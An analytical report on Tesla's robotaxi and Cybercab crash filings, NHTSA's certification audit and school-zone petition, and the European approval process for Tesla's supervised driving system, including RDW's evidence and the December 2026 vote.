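Remote operators can drive Tesla's robotaxis and have crashed some of them. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026), relaying Electrek, describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control, among the 36 robotaxi reports filed by then. In July 2025 a monitor in Austin couldn't get a stopped car to move. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 a remote operator drove into a construction barrier at 9 miles per hour. Two collisions in August happened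 at about 1 mile per hour or less, in tight spaces with no passengers aboard.

Operators step in when a car is stuck, often somewhere awkward, so a few scrapes are unsurprising. Five collisions would be a good record for 10,000 remote takeovers but a poor one for 100, and Tesla doesn't disclose how many takeovers there have been. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car, except that they have a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 miles per hour, which Waymo had used only in training.

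Neither arrangement replaces a driver's foot on the brake in a sudden emergency.

People inside the Cybercab can do even less. Tesla began selling the car to selected customers in November 2026, with the first deliveries due in December, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached* (2026) describes touchscreen controls that move the car short distances at up to about 2 miles per hour. Operating them requires a driving licence, and owners may not use them to drive on public roads.

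### Crashes in the federal filings

By November 2026, NHTSA's public file on automated driving contained 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives a median speed before impact of 1 mile per hour, and none of the crashes happened on a motorway. The fleet grew over those months, so the rise in reports doesn't show that the cars got worse.

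Four of the reports involve Cybercabs in Austin, all at 5 miles per hour or less and without injuries. In two of them, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised edge in a car park, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. In the fourth, a Cybercab with a monitor on board drove into a large pothole full of water.

Tesla reported four more Cybercab crashes to NHTSA under Level 2 systems. It tests some Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers in places where it has no permit for driverless cars. One of these hit a car on a Philadelphia motorway at 53 miles per hour, and two others were in crashes that caused minor injuries. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) notes that Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault. These prototypes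 are arguably still Level 4 under SAE International's definitions. Tesla keeps their faster and more harmful crashes separate from the robotaxi record by filing them under Level 2.

In its October report, Tesla claimed zero injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles. The figure excludes miles driven with monitors or by the test cars with steering wheels. The record is encouraging but short. At the national rate that RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 2.4 injuries over that distance and would have none about 9% of the time by chance.

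The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a September 2026 filing from Dallas that complicates Tesla's figure. A robotaxi with two riders inside drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour near roadworks, and one rider said they had sought medical care. The trip falls outside Tesla's figure if a monitor was on board, and Tesla may also not accept that the pothole caused an injury.

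### The certification audit and the school-zone petition

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* explains that any car not meeting them needs an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla didn't apply for one, according to dpa-AFX's *Tesla lässt ausgewählte Käufer Robotaxis vorbestellen*, and maintains that the Cybercab complies.

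NHTSA opened an audit of that claim on 3 September 2026, the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 cars. The agency wants to see the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car like this. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. The opening document makes no finding. The audit concerns the car's equipment and paperwork, so a result in Tesla's favour would not show how well the software drives.

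A petition NHTSA received on 23 September alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. It links to three videos, which, if genuine, could show that this happened but not how often. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. On 9 October the agency opened a file to evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the petition and start an investigation.

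Tesla expanded while the audit continued, opening Cybercab rides in Dallas on 19 November. Two days earlier, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 773 Cybercabs, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

### The dispute over staged release

The best argument for Tesla's approach is the amount of driving it produces. Owners drove a billion miles with FSD in the first 50 days of 2026, a rate that covers RAND's 275 million miles in about two weeks. They meet rare situations that no test team would find, and Tesla can send a correction to every car within days or weeks.

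Keeping a system in the laboratory until it is perfect may also lead to more deaths. If FSD really does halve the rate of major collisions on each kind of road, as the raw comparison suggests, its supervised miles from January to October 2025 involved about 370 fewer major collisions than manual driving would have.

Opponents reply that Tesla gave a safety driver's job to people with no training, shift limits or supervisor, and that other road users never agreed to take part. Koopman cites anecdotal reports of drunk people relying on FSD to get home, and driver monitoring so permissive that the system can stay on when the driver isn't paying attention. Tesla's figures are some reassurance, since even with such drivers the supervised cars don't seem to crash more than manually driven ones, but this answers the objection only if the comparison is sound.

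The objection to removing the human is harder to answer, because it applies even if all Tesla's supervised statistics are correct. Tesla presented its published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands when seeking approval for a system that keeps the driver. For the robotaxis, it needed to know what would have happened each time a person stepped in if nobody had.

Tesla is better placed than anyone to find out what would have happened if the human had not taken over. Its monitors in Austin were employees in a small number of cars, so Tesla could have replayed each of their interventions in simulation, as Waymo did for 6.1 million miles of its own testing. It could do the same with a random sample of owners' takeovers. If it has done this work, outsiders would learn more from the published results than from another billion supervised miles.

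## The European approval of Tesla's supervised system

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the European Union requires type approval, which means a national authority must approve a new type of vehicle or system before anyone can sell or use it. Tesla therefore had to convince a regulator that FSD would be safe on European roads, although its safety would depend on thousands of drivers whom the regulator would never test. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system on 10 April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands.

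The usual rules for Level 2 systems are in UN Regulation 171, which calls them driver control assistance systems (DCAS). The original version, published as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) in the Official Journal of the European Union, entered into force in September 2024. Its introduction states that drivers tend to supervise a better system less, which is the difficulty Bainbridge had described. The regulation also accepts that a system might not follow every country's traffic rules, and states that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". As under ISO 26262, the manufacturer may count the driver as a safeguard, and many of the detailed rules exist to justify doing so.

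### From a glance away to a full stop

The system may switch on only if the driver is belted into the seat and the car can check for inattention. It must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. Above 10 kilometres per hour, looking away starts a countdown.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
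|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begun bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

These are the latest permitted times, and a manufacturer can warn sooner or skip a stage. But a car that waits the full five seconds warns too late if a hazard appears just after the driver looks down and leaves less than five seconds to react. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard was visible in 109 Autopilot crashes, and in 50 of them it was visible for less than five seconds.

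The car must first ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with their hands off it, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. If the car has to start an emergency stop more than once because the driver doesn't respond, it must keep the system off for the rest of the trip.

The drafters also addressed brief glances at the road, which had kept restarting Ford's count before the San Antonio crash. A glance counts only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds. The Ford driver's three glances totalled no more than 0.4 seconds, so at most one could have counted. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, but they can choose the strategy.

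Current monitoring does not measure the driver's understanding. The drafters acknowledged that it detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

### Overriding the system, and knowing its limits

A driver must be able to override the system at any time. Braking harder than the system cancels its speed control until the driver deliberately restores it, while pressing the accelerator overrides it only temporarily. Turning the wheel must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The system may stay on while the driver makes a small correction, such as steering around a pothole, the kind of shared control the NTSB prefers.

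Regulation 171 doesn't allow the car to switch to another system that keeps it moving, such as cruise control, when the driver turns the system off. This rule would have helped some of the Autopilot drivers who switched off the steering and left the cruise control running. But turning the wheel doesn't have to switch off the whole system, so a driver could still be unsure which functions remain on. The manufacturer has to use the display and warnings to prevent that confusion.

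The manufacturer must also list the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions beyond which it isn't designed to help. If the car detects that it has crossed one, it must tell the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a way the driver can control. If the car can't detect a particular boundary, the manufacturer must convince the authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. Low sun is an obvious test of this rule for a car that relies on cameras.

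To keep errors controllable, the regulation limits how sharply the system may steer. In normal lane keeping, sideways acceleration may not exceed 3 metres per second squared and may increase by no more than about 5 metres per second squared each second. On a straight road, a car that used both limits fully would move a metre sideways in about 1.1 seconds, slightly slower than openpilot's limit allows.

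Many other requirements are less strict. The regulation uses "shall" for what a system must always do, "shall aim to" for what may not always be achievable, and "shall be designed to" for what inspectors can check more easily in the design than on the road. Responding to traffic lights and stop signs falls into the last group, so one missed stop sign doesn't automatically breach the regulation.

This wording suits hand-written rules better than an end-to-end network, which contains no written rule about stop signs for an inspector to read. The manufacturer can describe its training data, its tests and any limits placed around the network, but the inspector must still judge the design largely by its performance. The drafters had called performance difficult to verify for these requirements.

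### What the manufacturer reports

After approval, the manufacturer must tell the authority as soon as practical about any "safety-critical occurrence" it learns of. This means a collision in which the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, and either someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar device went off. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system contributed and, if it probably did, describe any planned remedy.

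At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report the distance driven, the known safety-critical occurrences, how often the car stopped because the driver was unresponsive, and how often the system switched itself off. It must state the share of that distance for which the driver had set a speed above the limit.

The compulsory list doesn't include driver takeovers. An authority that receives only these figures can calculate how often the supervised car crashes, but not how many dangerous errors its drivers caught. It can ask for more data, but the manufacturer can refuse.

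### Amendments that gave the car more initiative

Under the original version, the driver had to command a manoeuvre such as a lane change or a turn, or confirm the system's suggestion. The text also mentioned "system-initiated manoeuvres", which the car starts without asking, but left their detailed rules blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the first major revision (the "01 series") introduced rules for such manoeuvres and allowed some systems to skip the hands-on requests. The revision became binding on 26 September 2025, after no country had objected within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

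UN members adopted a second revision in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). If it followed the same timetable, it was probably not yet binding at the start of December. According to the *Briefing* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, the draft would let the car start manoeuvres on motorways while the driver's hands were off the wheel. On urban and rural roads, the car could start them only while the driver's hands were on the wheel.

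Some governments were uneasy about the pace. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked in January whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. This explains the number of revisions but does not answer China's question. The chair of the wider working party said he would welcome safety data from any delegation. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

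A further proposal, sent for a vote in November 2026, would let cars travel at up to 130 kilometres per hour on "highway-like" roads without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also clarifies how repeatable the behaviour of "non-rule-based" algorithms has to be in tests. Regulators evidently need to decide how to treat a trained network that passes a test once and behaves differently the next time.

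### The exemption for new technology

FSD, as RDW approved it, goes beyond what these rules allow in some respects. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and RDW's explanations don't restrict this to motorways. Even the second revision, as ETSC describes it, would require hands on the wheel in towns when the car starts a manoeuvre. RDW's two explanations don't list the requirements it exempted Tesla from.

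Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allowed Tesla to seek approval anyway. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* describes it as an exemption for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules. A national authority can issue a temporary permit if the applicant shows a comparable level of safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*. Ford used the same exemption to bring BlueCruise to European motorways.

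The permit is valid only in the country that issues it, though other countries can recognise it individually. Meanwhile, the issuing country's authority asks the European Commission to extend it to the whole Union. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of national experts, votes on the request.

Some exemption of this kind is hard to avoid, because nobody can write detailed requirements for a system that doesn't exist yet. Under Regulation 171, RDW could check a five-second warning with a stopwatch, but to decide whether an exempt system offers comparable safety, it had to choose what to compare the system with and how much evidence was enough.

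### How RDW reached its decision

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June 2026, is the fullest account of that work. It reports that RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather.

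RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. It compared test vehicles using the system with the most recent Tesla models without it, which had to comply with European safety rules. RDW says that it checked how Tesla collected the data and that its own data experts independently reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

The choice of recent Teslas was sensible because it avoids the flaw in Tesla's American advertising, which compares its cars with a much older national fleet. RDW's own tests matter too, because a manufacturer could leave awkward situations out of the data it submits.

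But 1,000 runs are too few to show how the car handles rare events. Even if the car had passed every one, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000 in situations like those tested. The 1.8 million kilometres driven is also a short distance for comparing rates of serious crashes. At the rate in Tesla's North American data, manually driven Teslas would have about 0.6 major collisions over that distance. FSD would have a fair chance of having none whether it was twice as safe as manual driving or twice as dangerous.

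RDW must therefore have relied mainly on its tests, the design documents and more frequent events, such as hard braking or minor contacts. It hasn't published which events it compared, how often they happened, or how wide the margin of error was.

The comparison, like Tesla's American crash rates, measures each car and its driver together, not the software alone. That is the right measure for a Level 2 approval, but the result applies only to drivers who supervise as well as those in the test vehicles.

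RDW doesn't describe those drivers. If they were trained staff who caught 99.5% of dangerous errors, and ordinary owners caught 98% (both figures are invented), the owners would miss four times as many errors with the same software and car.

Tesla also cannot simply fill the gap with its much larger American record. In its first explanation, RDW stressed that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable because their software and functions differ.

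### From "safer" to "at least as safe"

In that first explanation, RDW wrote that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After the June debate, it wrote that the same monitoring made FSD "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", and gave no reason for the change.

The later wording is easier to defend. An authority can believe that a system meets the required standard without evidence to rank it above its competitors, and "at least as safe" better fits a legal test of comparable safety.

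Even the weaker claim needs more support than the comparison RDW described, because comparing Teslas with and without FSD can't by itself show how FSD compares with hands-free systems from BMW or Ford. RDW might have other data on those systems. If it doesn't, it is relying on the strictness of Tesla's driver monitoring and assuming that stricter monitoring makes up for giving the software more to do.

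### Twenty-four million kilometres

RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it didn't define "relevant". TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* raised the question of what the non-relevant incidents were.

By the rule of three, no incidents in 24 million kilometres means the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 8 million kilometres. How reassuring that is depends on what RDW counted as an incident. The following table applies American rates to the same distance, about 15 million miles.

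| Possible meaning of "relevant incident" | Expected number | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| A death, at the 2013 American average | 0.16 | 85% |
| A collision that deploys an airbag or similar device, at the rate for manually driven Teslas | 7.6 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| A reported injury, at the 2013 American average | 11.5 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If RDW meant deaths, the record is almost no evidence either way, and Tesla's cars would have to drive about 18 times as far to reach RAND's target of 275 million miles. If it meant every injury or airbag deployment, the record would be remarkably good. Dutch roads and traffic differ from American ones, so the exact odds are not very reliable.

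The figure may have a narrower meaning. Even at the lower rate that Tesla reports for FSD in North America, you would expect about three major collisions over this distance, and the chance of none would be about 5%. RDW may have left out crashes that other drivers caused, or ones in which it saw no sign that the system was to blame. That would be reasonable for an authority looking for defects, but the figure could not then be usefully compared with ordinary crash rates, which include such crashes.

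The distance also averages only about 600 kilometres per car, over little more than two months. Many of the Dutch drivers were still new to the system in June, and attention can slip within weeks, as it did among the Volvo drivers in the MIT and IIHS study. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how they would supervise FSD after a year.

RDW can notice a decline through Tesla's mandatory reports, which it has made monthly instead of yearly for the time being. It says it can investigate or impose measures. With monthly reports, RDW should see a rise in crashes sooner than it would with yearly ones, particularly after an update. It could learn much more if it also required Tesla to report drivers' takeovers and to simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. RDW hasn't published the contents of the reports.

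### Strict monitoring against overreliance

RDW justifies the approval by how the software and the driver work together. FSD does more of the driving than most Level 2 systems, which could make drivers complacent, but the car monitors them closely and temporarily locks them out of the system if they are persistently inattentive. RDW says that reading a newspaper at the wheel is neither permitted nor possible. TechCentral.ie reports that drivers also get a strike for looking away during a manoeuvre.

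Monitoring drivers with a camera could make a supervised system safer. A system that makes twice as many dangerous errors is still safer if its drivers miss only a quarter as many of them. Many of the drivers in the Autopilot crashes NHTSA investigated were not watching the road, and a camera that kept their eyes on it would have given them a chance to brake.

ETSC thinks RDW and the UN's regulators expect too much of such cameras. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argues that a driver who is looking towards the road may still not be ready to act, because their mind may be elsewhere. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, says that asking people to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster". In its January briefing, ETSC says that drivers at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings have little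 chance of overriding a bad decision by the system unless they already have a foot on the brake.

The psychology behind this objection is well supported, and even Regulation 171's drafters accepted much of it, but it can't establish how large the effect is in European Teslas. A driver whose mind is wandering may still react to an obvious danger sooner than one looking at a phone. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often owners with months of experience miss a real error while the camera classifies them as attentive.

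ETSC also complains that nobody has published such evidence. In January it said it knew of no data showing that the safeguards for earlier systems were sufficient on real roads. It pointed out that the EU has no equivalent of the NTSB or NHTSA to collect crash reports on these systems and investigate them independently, and called for a new agency to do so. By December, according to KultureGeek's *Tesla FSD*, ETSC was asking member states to oppose the approval, partly because of the lack of transparency about the Dutch tests.

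RDW answers that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it can't always give details. Tesla has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because competitors could learn from a full test report how its software works and where it fails. Companies may also be less candid with an authority that publishes everything they submit.

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a network's design or training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold the definition of a relevant incident, the number of collisions or the margin of error in a comparison. Tesla already publishes crash rates in the studies it prepared for European regulators, so at least some of these figures can't be very sensitive. RDW could also let independent researchers examine the data under a confidentiality agreement.

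### The speed setting

The other main objection, which is easier to check, is that FSD can exceed speed limits. A setting called speed offset lets the driver tell the car to exceed the posted limit by a chosen percentage. TechCentral.ie reports that Sweden's Transport Administration wrote in a letter obtained by Reuters that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed this ability.

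Sweden was asking for more than Regulation 171 requires. The version published in the Official Journal of the European Union allows the driver to choose a maximum speed above the limit, but the car must then display a signal. If the limit falls below the chosen speed, the car must adopt the new limit, and the driver must deliberately raise the speed again. The regulation forbids a default offset, which would carry the extra speed over from one limit to the next. If Tesla's setting works that way, it is one of the features that needed an exemption.

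Tesla reached a compromise with Germany and cut the maximum offset above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. In a 50-kilometre-per-hour zone, that lowers the highest speed the setting allows from 75 kilometres per hour to 55. Assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would need 48 metres to stop from 75 kilometres per hour, 30 metres from 55, and 26 metres from 50.

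The cut removes most of the added danger, but the remaining 10% offset is hard to justify on safety grounds. Tesla could argue that a car driving slightly over the limit fits in with the traffic around it. Human drivers make the same argument, and a Level 2 driver remains legally responsible for speeding. But a regulator that approves the offset approves equipment that helps people break the law, which is why some road-safety officials object to any offset.

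Tesla also renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after objections from Germany's transport ministry. NHTSA had worried that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust, so the new name may help keep future buyers from trusting the system too much. It may have less effect on people who bought the system under the old name.

### The vote in December

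The committee discussed the Dutch request in June and October 2026 without voting. Its agenda for 15 December sets aside thirty minutes for the request "with possible vote", according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

France had been one of the main obstacles. In July its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused a national approval because of concerns about speeding and driver attention. As late as 18 November, his ministry told Tesla Mag that it was too early to take a position. On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour, according to Tesla Mag's *« La France votera en faveur »*.

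The minister gave three reasons: road tests by his ministry's technical staff, technical changes to the system, and guarantees from Tesla. Entrevue's *Conduite assistée Tesla* quotes a ministry statement that Tesla made the changes at France's request. KultureGeek notes that the minister described neither the changes nor the guarantees, so outsiders can't check whether they resolved France's objections.

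Germany hasn't approved the system nationally either, but its transport ministry said in October that it supported rapid European approval. Tesla Mag's population figures show how close Germany's support brings the request to a majority.

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
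| Needed for approval | 15 | 65% |

Spain, Poland or Romania alone could add the country and population still needed for approval, while smaller countries would have to join in pairs. The 12 countries that recognised the Dutch approval don't have to vote for the European one, so the number in favour could also fall. Governments will vote partly on their trust in RDW, because the published evidence is too limited for them to repeat its assessment.

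If the committee votes yes, Tesla could offer the system throughout the EU once the Commission formally adopts the decision. If the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and countries would have to withdraw the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie. On 4 December, the committee could also postpone the vote again.
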